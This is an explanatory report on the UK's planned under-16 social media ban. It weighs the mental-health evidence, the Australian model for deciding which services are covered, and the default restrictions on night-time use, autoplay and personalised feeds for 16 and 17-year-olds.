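DSIT had itself funded the most thorough assessment of the evidence. Amy Orben, who leads a research group on digital technology and mental health at Cambridge, directed the work with a consortium of 14 academics. They finished in May 2025, and DSIT published the results on 20 January 2026, the day Kendall told MPs about the consultation.

Orben's team carried out an umbrella review (a review of reviews) on how time spent on social media relates to adolescents' mental health. They found seven systematic reviews and rated one as high quality and the other six as critically low. The executive summary of DSIT's *Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media on children* (2026) describes the overall link as a "small but consistent correlation", in which adolescents who spent more time on social media reported somewhat poorer mental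 health.

A correlation like this could arise because social media makes teenagers unhappy, because unhappy teenagers turn to social media, or because poverty, parenting or genes affect both. There is some support for the idea that mental illness leads to more social media use. The University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study* describes research from Orben's group, which found that adolescents with a mental health condition spent about 50 minutes more on social media on a typical day than others did.

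Studies that follow the same children over time can help show whether social media use or poor mental health came first. Some of those in the umbrella review found that heavier use came before a decline in mental health, but the results varied and other causes could explain them. An experiment that reduced teenagers' use and measured the effect would be much stronger evidence. The team found no such experiment on healthy adolescents, and rated the certainty that social media causes poorer mental health as low.

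According to the UK Government's full report, reviewers had often checked whether the link was stronger at some ages than at others, and had typically found no consistent difference. This research therefore does not identify an age at which social media becomes safe.

*Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* found only small links between social media use and symptoms of anxiety or depression in a survey of 365 adolescents, whose average age was 12.8. Having ever used social media, having an account and the age of first use each accounted for at most about 5% of the differences in scores. The strongest link was with age of first use, with children who had started younger having more symptoms. This fits the case for delay, but children who start at nine may also differ from those who start at thirteen in other ways, such as how closely their parents supervise them.

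### The London study

*Social networking site use, depressive and anxiety symptoms in adolescents* (Shen, Girela-Serrano and colleagues, 2026) provided stronger evidence of possible harm. It used data from SCAMP, a study of mobile phone use among London schoolchildren. Pupils from 31 schools reported at age 11 or 12 how long they spent on social networks each day, and answered standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety about two years later. The analysis covered 2,316 pupils for depression and 2,350 for anxiety.

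Pupils who used social networks for more than three hours a day had 1.70 times the odds of later having clinically significant depressive symptoms, and 1.60 times the odds of anxiety, compared with those who used them for half an hour or less. These are ratios of odds, not of risks. If 13 in 100 light users had depressive symptoms, about 20 in 100 heavy users would. That difference is substantial, although the margin of error around 1.70 is wide, from 1.19 to 2.42.

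The increase appeared only among the heaviest users, about one pupil in eight. The researchers found no evidence that pupils who spent up to two hours a day did worse than those who spent almost none. Sleep problems accounted for 38% of the link with depressive symptoms and 26% of the link with anxiety. Ministers cited the study's findings on sleep in the progress statement.

Shen and colleagues adjusted for sex, ethnicity, parents' occupation and emotional problems at the start. They still found the link when they left out pupils who already had such problems, so early unhappiness is less likely to explain all of it. They could not adjust directly for mental illness in the family or for bullying. The children reported their own use, and only about a third of the 6,590 who began the study were in the final analysis. The researchers collected the data between 2014 and 2018, when children had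 fewer platforms to choose from, and they suggest that the effects may be greater now.

The pupils were 11 or 12 when they reported their social media use, so the platforms' own minimum age of 13 should already have kept most of them out. The study therefore supports enforcing a limit of 13 at least as well as it supports raising the limit to 16. An earlier analysis of the same pupils covered ages closer to those in dispute. It found that use at 13 to 15 was associated with depressive and anxiety symptoms at the time, but did not predict who would develop clinically significant symptoms at 16 to 18. This result is also limited, because the pupils reached those later ages during the pandemic, when online friendships may have protected teenagers from loneliness.

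Shen and colleagues did not recommend a ban. They suggested early secondary school lessons on digital literacy and sleep, and help aimed at the heaviest users.

### Children at high risk

A study of average effects can miss serious harm to some children. If social media badly harmed five children in a hundred, helped another five by the same amount and made no difference to the rest, the average effect would be zero.

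Orben's team therefore treated harm to individuals separately. They list deaths, sexual exploitation and distress from bullying among the documented harms, and say these need urgent attention whatever the average effect turns out to be. They point out that a few severe reactions can be enough to get a medicine withdrawn, but no comparable rule applies to apps.

The expert panel that advised ministers during the consultation reached a similar view. The paediatrician Russell Viner chaired it, and its members included Orben and the social psychologist Sonia Livingstone. According to DSIT's *Expert panel for growing up in an online world*, its job was to support and challenge ministers. In the progress statement, the government summarised the panel's preliminary position as being that high-risk young people suffer known harms, others benefit, and the negative effects are small when averaged over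 everyone. The panel regarded features that encourage excessive use as a credible concern.

The minutes include details that ministers left out of that summary. Very high use is linked to poor outcomes, often because it takes time from sleep, schoolwork or seeing friends, but panel members found little evidence that harm begins at a particular number of hours. They also suspected that heavy use is sometimes a sign of existing difficulties. On 5 June, ten days before the decision, a subgroup met to discuss age. It noted that younger adolescents are especially sensitive to embarrassment and their peers' opinions, while older ones may both face more risks and gain more from being online. It concluded that there is "no clear evidence for a single optimal threshold or intervention".

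That conclusion doesn't rule out a minimum age. Any age limit is a rough rule because children mature at different speeds, and the panel recognised that policymakers needed clear ages to work with even though academics disagreed. But ministers could not claim that their advisers had identified 16 as the right age.

The evidence on high-risk children also concerns particular dangers, such as messages from strangers or streams of posts about self-harm. The government could keep children off the platforms or remove the dangers, and it did some of both. The ban doesn't rely on companies to find every dangerous post, but it also removes children who were in no danger.

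### The experiments came too late

Ministers made their decision before better evidence was due. The IRL ("In Real Life") Trial is the first randomised trial of social media limits among healthy teenagers, according to the Bradford Institute for Health Research's *Bradford will be the site of the world's first major trial*. Schools were due to start the six-week intervention in autumn 2026. Pupils aged 12 to 15 install a research app that either only records their use or limits the main platforms to an hour a day and blocks them at night. Everyone in a year group gets the same version, because the limit would affect a teenager differently if their friends were all still online. Digital Watch's *UK study tests social media restrictions on children's mental health* describes this design and says findings are expected in summer 2027.

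By then the ban should be in force. Born in Bradford, the research programme that runs the trial, planned to finish collecting data before Christmas 2026 so that the law would not affect the comparison. The results will help show whether cutting down on social media changes anxiety and sleep over six weeks, but they will be weaker evidence about the effects of going without it until 16.

DSIT's own trial with families included the complete removal of social media apps. The government had said in the consultation paper that these pilots would inform its decisions, but it announced the ban in June, before publishing the results in July. According to EMARKETER's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs*, families in all three groups reported better sleep, mood and concentration. Removing the apps brought the largest gains in focus and family time, but also the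 most severe social and emotional difficulties. An overnight curfew was the easiest restriction to follow and improved sleep most consistently. These are families' own impressions over a few weeks, so they are weak evidence of lasting benefit, but they suggest that a milder measure could bring some of the gains with fewer social difficulties.

Evidence from Australia did not settle the matter either, because its ban was only six months old when Britain made its decision. The panel heard that fewer younger users were reporting that they had accounts, but it could not be sure the law was the reason and warned against drawing early conclusions. Many children had kept their existing accounts. Nobody yet knew whether Australian teenagers had become happier or safer.

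### Proof, precaution, parents and norms

Ministers used four kinds of justification in the progress statement, some stronger than others. One was a claim of proof. Kendall wrote in the foreword that social media "is causing real harm" and put mental health first among the things it affects. Ten pages later, the same document says of heavy use and poor mental health that "we don't definitely know at the moment if one causes the other". The later passage is the accurate one. Kendall's claim holds for grooming and for some children who saw material about self-harm, but nobody has proved that social media harms the mental health of teenagers in general, or that the harm ends at 16.

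Precaution is a better foundation. One of the government's stated principles was "If something looks like it could cause real harm, we will act." Orben's team set out the dilemma fairly in their report. Past generations have often panicked about new media, and restricting a harmless technology takes away children's freedoms for nothing. But if the state waits for certainty about a harmful one, damage builds up, and a study can take four years or more from the first funding application to publication.

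Precaution is a good reason to act before there is proof, but it does not determine which action ministers should take. It is most convincing when the protective measure does little harm, and the ban harms children who depend on these platforms for company. Restricting the riskiest features and enforcing the age limit of 13 would also have been precautionary. Dennis Ougrin, who leads research on young people's resilience at Queen Mary University of London, told the Science Media Centre that he would support a ban if good evidence showed a substantial fall in self-harm, depression, exploitation and cyberbullying, but he did not think such evidence existed.

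Parental demand probably explains why the government acted so quickly. That demand was real, even on the more reliable figure of about three in four parents. It is also a legitimate reason to act in a democracy, since parents have to live with the rules. But it cannot show that 16 is the right age, and many of the same parents would have accepted a lower one.

The argument about norms best explains why ministers wanted a ban on whole platforms. They compared social media with alcohol, which most people agree is not for children even though many teenagers drink it. James Davenport of BCS, the professional body for computing, had made the same comparison in his comments to the Science Media Centre. He said that most 16 and 17-year-olds have tried alcohol, yet very few people want to repeal the age limit. A norm needs a simple rule that parents can repeat, such as "not until you're 16", rather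 than a list of permitted functions. The argument also holds despite the weak evidence on average harm, because it concerns what children expect of one another. A child without an account isn't left out if nobody else in the class has one. But this is a prediction, and it will be wrong if most of the class stays online in secret.

On balance, the government based its decision on precaution and parental demand, and its wish to change norms explains the form the decision took. Scientific evidence supports action on heavy use, lost sleep and dangerous contact, but it does not favour 16 over other ages. The government probably took that age from Australia and from parents' campaigns, which had made it the focus of the debate before the consultation opened. Ministers could have said so without embarrassment, because governments often have to set age limits without a scientific threshold to guide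 them.

### How researchers will study the ban

Wellcome is funding ten studies of how the ban affects young people's mental health. The teams are collecting data before the ban starts so that they can compare it with later data from the same or similar groups. Sebastian describes the studies as follows.

| Team | Participants | What it will examine |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford (Sarah Bauermeister) | Up to 40,000 pupils | Loneliness, sleep, bullying, self-harm and harmful content, and which groups benefit |
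| Cardiff (Stephan Collishaw, Kelly Morgan) | Over 100,000 young people, through a survey that reaches about 98% of Welsh secondary schools | Mental health and online behaviour, and how families and schools affect the results |
| Oxford (Mina Fazel, Holly Bear) | Young people at the margins, such as migrants and those in care or outside mainstream education | Benefits and unintended harms, with a comparison to countries that have no such ban |
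| Birmingham (Victoria Goodyear, Miranda Pallan) | Ages 8 to 18 | Sleep, physical activity and relationships, partly through wearable devices |
| King's College London (Gemma Knowles, Haruka Goto) | Over 3,000 aged 11 to 14 | Mental health, misogynistic content and online sexual harassment |
| Edinburgh (Alex Kwong, Aja Murray) | 3,300 people in four existing studies, and 750 in closer detail | Depression, anxiety, sleep and social connection, including effects on girls and neurodivergent children |
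| Born in Bradford (Dan Lewer) | Young people in the Born in Bradford study | Phone use, compliance, and what happens when teenagers regain access at 16 |
| Manchester (Margarita Panayiotou) | – | A method for judging effects across family life, education and friendships, and over time |
| London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (Mark Petticrew, Amrit Kaur Purba) | Under-16s, and young adults whom the ban does not affect | Whether harms fall or move elsewhere, and effects on LGBTQ+ and neurodivergent young people |
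| University College London (Francesca Solmi) | About 12,000 aged 11 to 18 | Anxiety and depression, including differences on either side of the age limit |

Comparing teenagers before and after spring 2027 would not be enough on its own to show what the ban did. New rules on chatbots and livestreaming are due within months of it, and teenagers' mental health may change for reasons unrelated to the internet. The studies with a comparison group are therefore likely to provide the best evidence of cause. If anxiety falls among 15-year-olds but not among young adults, or falls in Britain but not in countries without a ban, the law becomes a more plausible explanation. The comparison of teenagers just under 16 with those just over is also promising, because the two groups should otherwise be much alike.

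Researchers will test several of the objections to the ban. The Bradford team will study what happens when children turn 16 and the ban no longer applies to them, and Fazel and Bear will follow some of the young people most likely to lose support. None of the ten study descriptions mentions whether children become less willing to tell an adult about trouble online, although interviews in some of the studies may reveal this.

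Wellcome has asked the teams to follow participants for at least a year, so full results are unlikely before mid-2028. The government will also monitor surveys, data on how young people spend their time online, and police and health statistics on problems such as grooming and eating disorders. In the full response, the government said it would use its powers to change the rules if necessary to keep them effective. It did not say what result would persuade it to lower the age or lift the ban.

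## Which services would be closed to under-16s?

The UK government's progress statement said the ban would "include platforms like" Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube, Instagram, Facebook and X, so these six are examples rather than a complete list. Regulations will set the legal definition, and ministers intended to put them before Parliament by the end of 2026. Ministers "aim to use the same model as Australia" for that definition, so the Australian rules are the best guide to what else the ban would cover.

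### Why "social media" is hard to define

Banning under-16s from all user-to-user services, the Online Safety Act's main category, would be far too broad because it would stop a 15-year-old from messaging a parent on WhatsApp.

No single feature separates social media from other online services. Snapchat and WhatsApp both carry private messages, YouTube and Netflix both show videos, and strangers can talk to each other in a game as well as on X. A law could list the banned companies instead, but children might move to a new app before ministers updated the list.

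Australia's under-16 restrictions apply to a service only if it meets several conditions and is not excluded. The conditions are in section 63C of Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 and in rules that the communications minister made in July 2025 and amended in March 2026.

### The Australian test

eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, takes companies through the test in *How to assess if a service is an age-restricted social media platform*. The test applies to any online service that people in Australia can use, apart from broadcasting.

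Social interaction between users must be the service's only purpose or a significant one. eSafety defines "significant" as important and not incidental, and sets no threshold for the share of users or the time they spend. What people do on a service matters more than how the company describes it. Passive use also counts as social, so someone who follows a stranger's videos without ever commenting is interacting. Business dealings don't count, which excludes a marketplace whose only social element is customer reviews. A company that is unsure should presume its social purpose is significant.

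Users must be able to link to each other or interact, for example by following someone, sending a message or pressing a like button. They must also be able to post material, and eSafety counts a direct message as a post. These conditions exclude few services, because almost any service with a comment box meets both.

Since 26 March 2026, to qualify, the service must also have a recommender feature or a "logged-in feature". A recommender feature chooses what to show a user from information linked to the user's account, such as age, contacts or viewing history. A logged-in feature can be a feed that never ends, a count of views, likes or followers, or material that disappears after a time. Any one of these is enough, so a forum that shows posts in date order, with no algorithm, still qualifies if it displays the number of likes. The change therefore narrows the definition only slightly. Ministers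 presented it as aimed at the most addictive features in the Australian government's *Social media minimum age update targets harmful tools*, and the law firm Clayton Utz described it as a narrowing of the definition in *Social media minimum age restrictions*.

A service that meets all these conditions is still exempt if it belongs to one of eight excluded classes. For six of them, the excluded activity must be the service's sole or primary purpose:

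- messaging, email and calls;
- online games;
- information about products, such as reviews and technical support;
- professional networking;
- education;
- health.

The other two cover services with a significant purpose of connecting schools with families, or health care providers with patients. "Primary" is stricter than "significant", and the difference determines whether many services are exempt. A game may have a social side significant enough to meet the first condition and still be exempt because people come mainly to play.

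A company might avoid the rules by removing the listed features for everyone or by offering a separate children's app. Switching off social features just for children isn't enough, because eSafety looks at how people of all ages use the service.

As of April 2026, according to eSafety's *Social media 'ban' or delay FAQs*, ten services had to keep under-16s from having accounts: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. eSafety considered Discord, Messenger, Pinterest, Roblox, Steam, WhatsApp and YouTube Kids, among others, to be outside the definition. Strangers talk in groups on both Reddit and Discord, yet only Reddit is on the restricted list, so much depends on a judgement about a service's primary purpose. The lists are only eSafety's opinion, because it has no formal power to declare a service restricted, and companies can challenge its enforcement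 decisions. Reddit has gone to court over the ban, according to *The UK social media ban for children*, a commentary by the law firm CMS.

### Four services as examples

The table applies the test to four services and to YouTube's separate app for children. The Australian results are eSafety's published views, but the reasons are partly inferred because eSafety does not explain its conclusion for each service.

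| Service | Why it is in or out | Australia | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Meets every condition, and no exclusion fits | Closed | Closed (announced) |
| WhatsApp | Meets the conditions, but is mainly for messaging | Open | Open (announced as an intention) |
| Roblox | Probably meets the conditions, but is mainly for games | Open | Open, with limits on some functions (inferred) |
| YouTube | Meets every condition, and is not mainly educational | Closed | Closed (announced) |
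| YouTube Kids | Probably fails the condition on posting | Open | Open (inferred) |

TikTok is an easy case because users follow one another, post videos and comment on them, and an algorithm chooses what they see next. Many people only watch, but eSafety counts watching as social interaction.

The messaging exclusion keeps WhatsApp out of Australia's restrictions, although its users interact and post, and can make messages disappear, which is a logged-in feature. eSafety does not count public posts, location sharing or livestreams to a broad audience as messaging, so WhatsApp could lose its exemption if people began to use it mainly for its public channels. Snapchat also carries many private messages, but eSafety restricts it, probably because of its public videos and its map of friends' locations. The UK government's *Fact sheet* (2026), in its version of 15 June, states that ministers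 do not intend to include WhatsApp or Signal.

Roblox, where children play games that other users have made, told the Australian regulator that it was an exempt gaming platform, according to Information Age's *WhatsApp, Roblox, more may be forced to ban under 16s*. The regulator agreed. British ministers have not explicitly said that Roblox will stay open to under-16s, but the UK government noted that Australia exempts it and proposed limits on particular functions for games. The fact sheet also says that under-16s will still be able to play games online.

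Children may lose most from the rule on YouTube, since pupils use it for revision as well as entertainment. The education exclusion does not cover it, because it applies only to services whose sole or primary purpose is education. eSafety gives the example of a video platform with a wide range of content, including tutorials in history, science and mathematics, and says it is unlikely to qualify. Children would therefore lose access to chemistry channels along with the rest of YouTube, at least if they want an account.

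YouTube Kids does not let children upload videos or comment, which would explain the Australian result. *The UK's Under-16 Social Media Ban* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, lists it among the British exemptions as an educational platform, but neither the progress statement nor the full response names it. The educational label is doubtful because so much of the content is cartoons. The lack of uploads and comments is a better reason to expect it to stay open. Even if it does, it would be of little use to a 15-year-old studying for exams.

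### The planned British exemptions

Ministers promised a "narrowly defined list of exemptions" and gave educational services, e-commerce and music streaming as examples. Messaging services are also meant to stay open to under-16s. Nearly a third of respondents to the full survey had wanted educational and cultural sites, such as those of libraries and museums, to be exempt from age restrictions.

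This list differs slightly from Australia's. Australia has no separate exclusion for shops or music, but these services already fall outside its ban if social interaction is a minor part of what they offer. Australia also excludes health services, and eSafety directs children in distress to moderated mental health forums that remain open to them. British ministers have not announced a health exemption, though they may well include one. Without it, a support forum where young people reply to one another could meet the definition and be closed to the isolated teenagers whom critics of the ban worry about.

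The UK government said that services which do not meet the ban's criteria are out of scope, so a film service whose viewers cannot post anything needs no exemption. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *UK under-16s social media ban brings comprehensive curbs* (2026) suggests that any digital service not on the short British list of exemptions would be in scope by default, perhaps including video streaming, but this reads the list too literally for the ban itself.

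Osborne Clarke and CMS both ask what happens when an exempt kind of service sits inside a social media platform, as a shop does inside TikTok. If Britain follows Australia in judging a service by its main purposes, having a shop would not exempt the platform. It is unclear whether a child could still use just the shop.

### What remains undefined

The full response in July did not settle which services the measures covered, as Figueiredo (2026) noted the next day in *Latest UK social media safety package leaves plenty of questions unanswered*. Threads, Reddit, Kick and Twitch are on the Australian list but not among Britain's six examples. The phrase "platforms like" could cover all four, and it would be odd to leave out Threads and Reddit because they closely resemble X.

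The UK government also left open what would happen to existing accounts. In its full response, it said it would explain this to young people as it developed the regulations. The fact sheet says that under-16s "will no longer be able to use certain social media" from spring 2027, so children will presumably lose their existing accounts. It does not say whether companies must delete an account or may freeze it until the child turns 16, which matters to a 14-year-old with years of photos on Instagram. In Australia, platforms must find and close under-16s' accounts, and eSafety expects them to let children download their data first. Some platforms may restore an account when the child turns 16, but eSafety advises children not to count on it.

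The Australian law restricts only accounts, so a 12-year-old in Sydney can still watch most of YouTube without logging in. Australia's regulator argues that being logged in exposes children to more pressure, through notifications and features designed to keep them on the service. British ministers have used broader language, promising to ban companies from "offering their services" to under-16s. According to Orrick, the power they will use, section 214A of the Online Safety Act, lets them restrict access to a service as well as to its features.

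If the British ban covers viewing without an account, YouTube may have to check the age of every adult who follows a link to a video. If it covers only accounts, as in Australia, children can still watch chemistry lessons, but also much of what the ban was meant to keep from them. The Australian version seems more workable and fits better with ministers' promise not to stop children from learning online, but ministers have not said which they will choose.

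Smaller forums may be the hardest to classify. The Australian definition has no minimum size, so a forum for young model-railway enthusiasts could fall within it if members come mainly to chat and can like each other's posts. eSafety focuses its enforcement first on services with many children and risky features, and considers a company's size and expertise when judging whether it has done enough. This helps volunteers who run forums, but they still have a legal duty to comply.

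Osborne Clarke expects the British ban to reach smaller and less well-known sites too. The progress statement leaves this unclear. It describes the target as services whose combination of features has created "specifically risky environments", which hardly fits the railway forum, and as platforms where users post material "alongside algorithms". If the regulations require a recommendation algorithm, many small forums will escape the ban, but many will be covered if a like count or an endless feed is enough instead, as in Australia.

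### Where children might go instead

Critics of the ban argue that children who lose Instagram will keep socialising online by moving to services with weaker protection. Osborne Clarke reports that the Molly Rose Foundation warned of a false sense of safety that could lead to such a move. CMS compares the problem to gambling, where stricter regulation can coincide with greater use of the black market.

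The comparison with gambling fits some children better than others. A gambler can use an illegal site alone, but most teenagers want to be where their friends are, so they seem more likely to move to WhatsApp groups and games than to an obscure forum. A child looking for a community that encourages self-harm, however, may follow it to a site that ignores British law.

Children also face dangers on exempt services. The progress statement cites research by the organisation Protect Children on people who had viewed child sexual abuse material. Of those who had sought contact with a child online, 41% first did so through an online game. AAP's *Reddit to be captured under social media ban for kids* reports that the head of Australia's federal police said "sadistic men" were using Roblox to target young girls. Julie Inman Grant, who leads eSafety, accepted in reply that "exemption does not mean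 a platform is absolutely safe".

There is little evidence from Australia on how many children have moved to other services. In January 2026 eSafety acknowledged that under-16s might turn to messaging and gaming platforms, but gave no figures. It said it would watch for this and could restrict a service later if its use changed. Some likely substitutes soon closed to under-16s. Five days after the law took effect, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, told eSafety that its other app, Lemon8, met the definition and would have a minimum age of 16. The social apps Bluesky and Wizz also set a minimum age of 16. These changes show that the Australian model can reach beyond the largest platforms. Australia is still a weak test so far, because many children kept their old accounts and had no need to go elsewhere.

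The UK government replied that the Online Safety Act already protects children on thousands of other services, including small ones that pose risks. By June Ofcom had opened more than 100 investigations and issued over £4 million in fines. The government's answer is reasonable for companies that respond to the regulator, but less convincing for those that ignore it, as 4chan did.

Ministers also plan to limit livestreaming and contact with strangers on other services, including games. This is their best reply to the concern that children will move to other services, because the limits would cover some of those they are likely to choose. Unknown adults should not be able to start a conversation with a 13-year-old who moves from Snapchat to a game. The limits would not deal with bullying by classmates in a private group chat, which may become more common if the class moves to WhatsApp.

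Ofcom will also report to Parliament on its enforcement of online safety law. Within the first year of the new rules, the government will ask it to include how far children are getting round the ban, and to consider how it could use the findings to improve enforcement. Osborne Clarke describes this more broadly as a report on the ban's impact. A report limited to evasion would cover children who lie about their age to stay on TikTok but not those who move to Discord, which the ban may not cover. The government's monitoring of time online or the Wellcome studies might pick up that move.

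## What was decided about infinite scroll, autoplay and night-time use?

Under the ban, 16 and 17-year-olds will still be able to use the platforms that close to younger children. In July the government decided that they should start with a more limited version. Unless they change their settings, they will have no access to social media between midnight and 6am, no notifications during those hours, and no autoplay or personalised feed at any time.

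### How the features work together

Persuasive design features encourage people to stay longer on a service. Apps such as TikTok combine three of them. A personalised feed uses what the company knows about a user, such as age, interests and past activity, to predict which posts that person will want to see. Infinite scroll keeps loading more of these posts. Autoplay starts each video automatically, so the user keeps watching unless they decide to stop. Each feature would be weaker alone, since people can easily leave an endless feed of videos that don't interest them.

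Notifications bring back people who have already left. Likes and comments give them something to check, and a streak, which counts the consecutive days two friends have been in touch, gives them a reason not to miss a day. The phone records in the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) show that Danish teenagers averaged 3 hours and 19 minutes a day on social media. Their TikTok visits were the longest, at nearly six minutes on average, while the typical user opened Snapchat 25 times a day.

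Two small British studies look at how children experience these features. Revealing Reality's *Infinite Scroll*, which followed 21 children, found that they spent the vast majority of their TikTok time scrolling and very little of it socialising. Researchers for Ofcom's *Exploring the relationship between persuasive design on online platforms* (2026) spoke to 40 children aged 8 to 16 and found that few understood how the features could shape their behaviour. All 40 had said they spent more time online than they planned or realised, so the study cannot show how common this is.

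### What the government asked

The UK government's consultation paper put forward several remedies. Companies could switch off persuasive features for 13 to 15-year-olds, or bar that age group from the service if that was not technically possible. The law could set daily time limits or overnight curfews. Instagram and TikTok already offered versions of these, but children would not be able to dismiss the government's version. Companies could also prompt users to take a break. The questions in that part of the paper covered features and time limits but not prompts.

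The table shows the answers that the UK government published in its full response. They come from the open surveys, not the poll.

| Feature | Persuasive (full survey) | Persuasive (children's survey) | Should have an age limit (full survey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite scroll | 81% | 81% | 64% |
| Personalised recommendations | 78% | 62% | 64% |
| Autoplay | 70% | 59% | 57% |
| Alerts and notifications | 67% | – | 55% |
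| Likes, comments and similar | 66% | – | 55% |
| Streaks | – | 71% | – |

Some respondents thought a feature was persuasive but did not want an age limit on it. For infinite scroll, the share who found it persuasive was 17 percentage points higher than the share who wanted an age limit. Young people ranked streaks second, ahead of personalised recommendations and autoplay, but the July measures do not restrict streaks.

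### The pilots with 309 families

DSIT commissioned Savanta to test three restrictions with teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their parents. According to Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), the families followed their restriction from 2 to 31 May, with interviews before and afterwards. A control group changed nothing. The restrictions covered Snapchat, TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, X and Reddit, but not WhatsApp or YouTube. The planned ban includes YouTube, so even the families who removed the apps did not experience the full ban.

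| Group | Benefits reported | Problems reported | How well families kept to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes per app per day | More deliberate use, better focus on revision | Conversations cut short, frequent arguments over extra time | Least well |
| All six apps removed | Clearest gains in focus and family time | Lost contact with friends, distress in the first week | Well on the phone itself, but many used other devices |
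| No access from 9pm to 7am | Most consistent improvement in sleep | Missed late group chats, heavier use just before 9pm | Most easily, and many carried on afterwards |
| Control | Some became more aware of their use | Late-night scrolling and tiredness continued | – |

Teenagers under the curfew said they fell asleep faster and were less tired the next day. Their daytime use hardly changed, and many messaged more before the cut-off and caught up in the morning. Older teenagers tended to find a 9pm limit childish, and many participants suggested 10pm or 10:30pm instead.

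Removing the apps was hardest on teenagers who used Snapchat to keep up with friends. Parents expected them to switch to WhatsApp, but some teenagers did not have their friends' phone numbers and thought of WhatsApp as an app for older relatives. One 16-year-old reported feeling "chronically out of the loop". Others felt calmer after the first week. Total screen time did not always fall, because some teenagers turned to games, television or YouTube.

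The daily limit of 15 minutes per app was stricter than the one the government first described. In March the plan was for an hour a day on the most popular apps, according to Government Technology's *Children to pilot social media bans at home*. Many families thought 15 minutes was too short for a conversation, and some mistakenly thought it covered all the apps together. The poor result may therefore have more to do with how short the limit was than with having a limit at all.

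All these findings depend on what people told an interviewer. Savanta did not monitor the teenagers' phones, so it could not check whether they used social media less or slept longer. Everyone knew which rule they were following, and people who have put up with a restriction for a month may want to believe it helped. The families had volunteered, and Savanta considered their preferences when assigning them to groups. Some then switched to another group's rule because they could not manage their own. Exams and the half-term holiday also affected sleep and free time that month.

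The restrictions probably looked worse in this study than they would under a national rule, because the participants' friends were still online. The teenagers missed conversations that might not have taken place if everyone had faced the same limit. Savanta calls its findings exploratory and does not claim that the restrictions caused the improvements. The findings are more useful as evidence of which restrictions families can live with, and the curfew did best by that measure.

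### A six-second pause

The Danish experiment provides firmer evidence because it recorded phone use. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority recruited 269 teenagers aged 13 to 17, who installed an app called one sec. For two weeks the app only logged the time they spent on social media. The researchers then randomly assigned each teenager to one of three prompts for four weeks.

One group of teenagers had to wait six seconds each time they opened a social media app, then confirm that they still wanted to use it. Their daily use fell by 36%. A second group had to state how long they planned to stay. When that time ran out, they had to complete a small task, such as tracing a pattern on the screen, and set a new goal before continuing. Their use fell by 31%. For someone who had spent three hours a day on social media, either reduction would amount to about an hour a day. The third group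 had to say why they were opening the app and how they felt, but only on every fifth visit, and their use barely changed.

The pause reduced use by preventing visits. Teenagers in that group opened the apps 59% less often, though they stayed 40% longer each time. This suggests that many of the prevented visits had been habit, and that six seconds was long enough for people to notice they had no particular reason to open the app. The heaviest users cut down most, by 42% with the pause and 37% with the time goal.

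Both prompts also added about 15 minutes to the overnight gap between teenagers' last use of social media and their first use the next day. The researchers call this gap "potential sleep" because teenagers may spend some of it doing other things, such as watching television. Satisfaction with social media did not fall, but the teenagers' reported wellbeing did not improve either, even though they were using social media about a third less.

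The experiment had no group without a prompt, so the 31% and 36% are changes from each group's own first two weeks. The group with the occasional questions is a rough comparison, and its use barely changed, so a general decline in use probably doesn't explain the results. The participants were volunteers with an uneven mix of boys and girls, and the effects might fade after four weeks. The app worked only on the phone, and only with apps the teenagers had linked to it, so it would have missed any use that moved to a laptop.

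The government called these results "promising" in the consultation paper. Its July measures will require chatbots to introduce breaks for under-18s, but they don't include a pause or a time goal for social media. Leaving out the pause is surprising. The government preferred defaults to compulsory limits because defaults leave teenagers free to continue, and a pause does too. The evidence for a pause is also better than the evidence for an optional curfew.

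### Do teenagers leave default settings alone?

The effect of a default restriction depends on how many people leave it on. The government's main evidence on this was a trial described in Ofcom's *Protective defaults for social media platforms* (2026), in which about 95% of participants still had all their protective settings on at the end.

Ofcom ran the trial in December 2025 and January 2026 with 3,201 adults and 5,717 children aged 13 to 17. Participants scrolled through a mock social media feed, and a message after the sixth post invited them to review their settings. About three-quarters did, and 92% of them changed nothing. That figure was the same for adults, 16 and 17-year-olds and younger teenagers. The 95% also includes people who never opened the settings page.

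The settings controlled location sharing, suggested connections and messages from strangers. None closed the app at midnight or made the feed less interesting. The mock platform had no messaging, so participants lost nothing by blocking messages from strangers. Ofcom warns that such trials cannot reproduce the influence of friends or the consequences of real choices.

Earlier Ofcom trials tested defaults that changed what people could watch, and more participants rejected them. In Ofcom's *Boosting Children's Safety Online* (2025), 69% of children kept a pre-selected option not to see recommendations of harmful content. In an Ofcom trial with adults, 42% accepted a default that reduced sensitive content, compared with 24% who chose that option when nothing was pre-selected. Defaults affect behaviour, but the 95% figure is probably too high for a restriction that users notice every day.

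The full response also refers to Ofcom research on autoplay, a trial of 2,800 adults that tested whether they avoided videos flagged as harmful when the platform skipped them automatically. It did not test whether teenagers would leave autoplay off. The government's other evidence, that children usually keep the protective settings on their accounts, comes from Instagram's owner, Meta, which has an interest in showing that its teenage accounts work.

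### The July decision

The UK government chose four defaults for 16 and 17-year-olds on social media:

| Feature | Default setting | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the platform | Off | Midnight to 6am |
| Alerts and notifications | Muted | Midnight to 6am |
| Autoplay | Off | All day |
| Personalised feed, including adverts | Off | All day |

The user can reverse all of these default settings without a parent's permission. Ministers considered a compulsory curfew but thought it would take too much choice away from people who already have more independence in other parts of their lives. They also argued that a curfew might be unnecessary, because so many people keep default settings. The first argument is the better one and, unlike the second, does not depend heavily on the Ofcom trial.

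Ministers said the curfew starts at midnight, rather than at 9pm as in the pilots, because older teenagers go to bed later and may have to get up earlier to travel to school or college. The later start is easier to accept but should also have less effect, because much of the benefit in the pilots came from stopping teenagers from scrolling through the late evening. Someone who uses TikTok until 11:45pm and then goes to sleep will notice no difference. The rule is aimed at the smaller group who are still online after midnight, like the 16-year-old girl, quoted by the government, who told Internet Matters that she was on her phone at 3am on a school night.

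Daytime notifications, likes and comments will stay as they are. Ministers thought the four defaults would be enough for now and promised to keep the other features under review. They did not adopt a daily time limit, the restriction that families in the pilots found hardest to follow.

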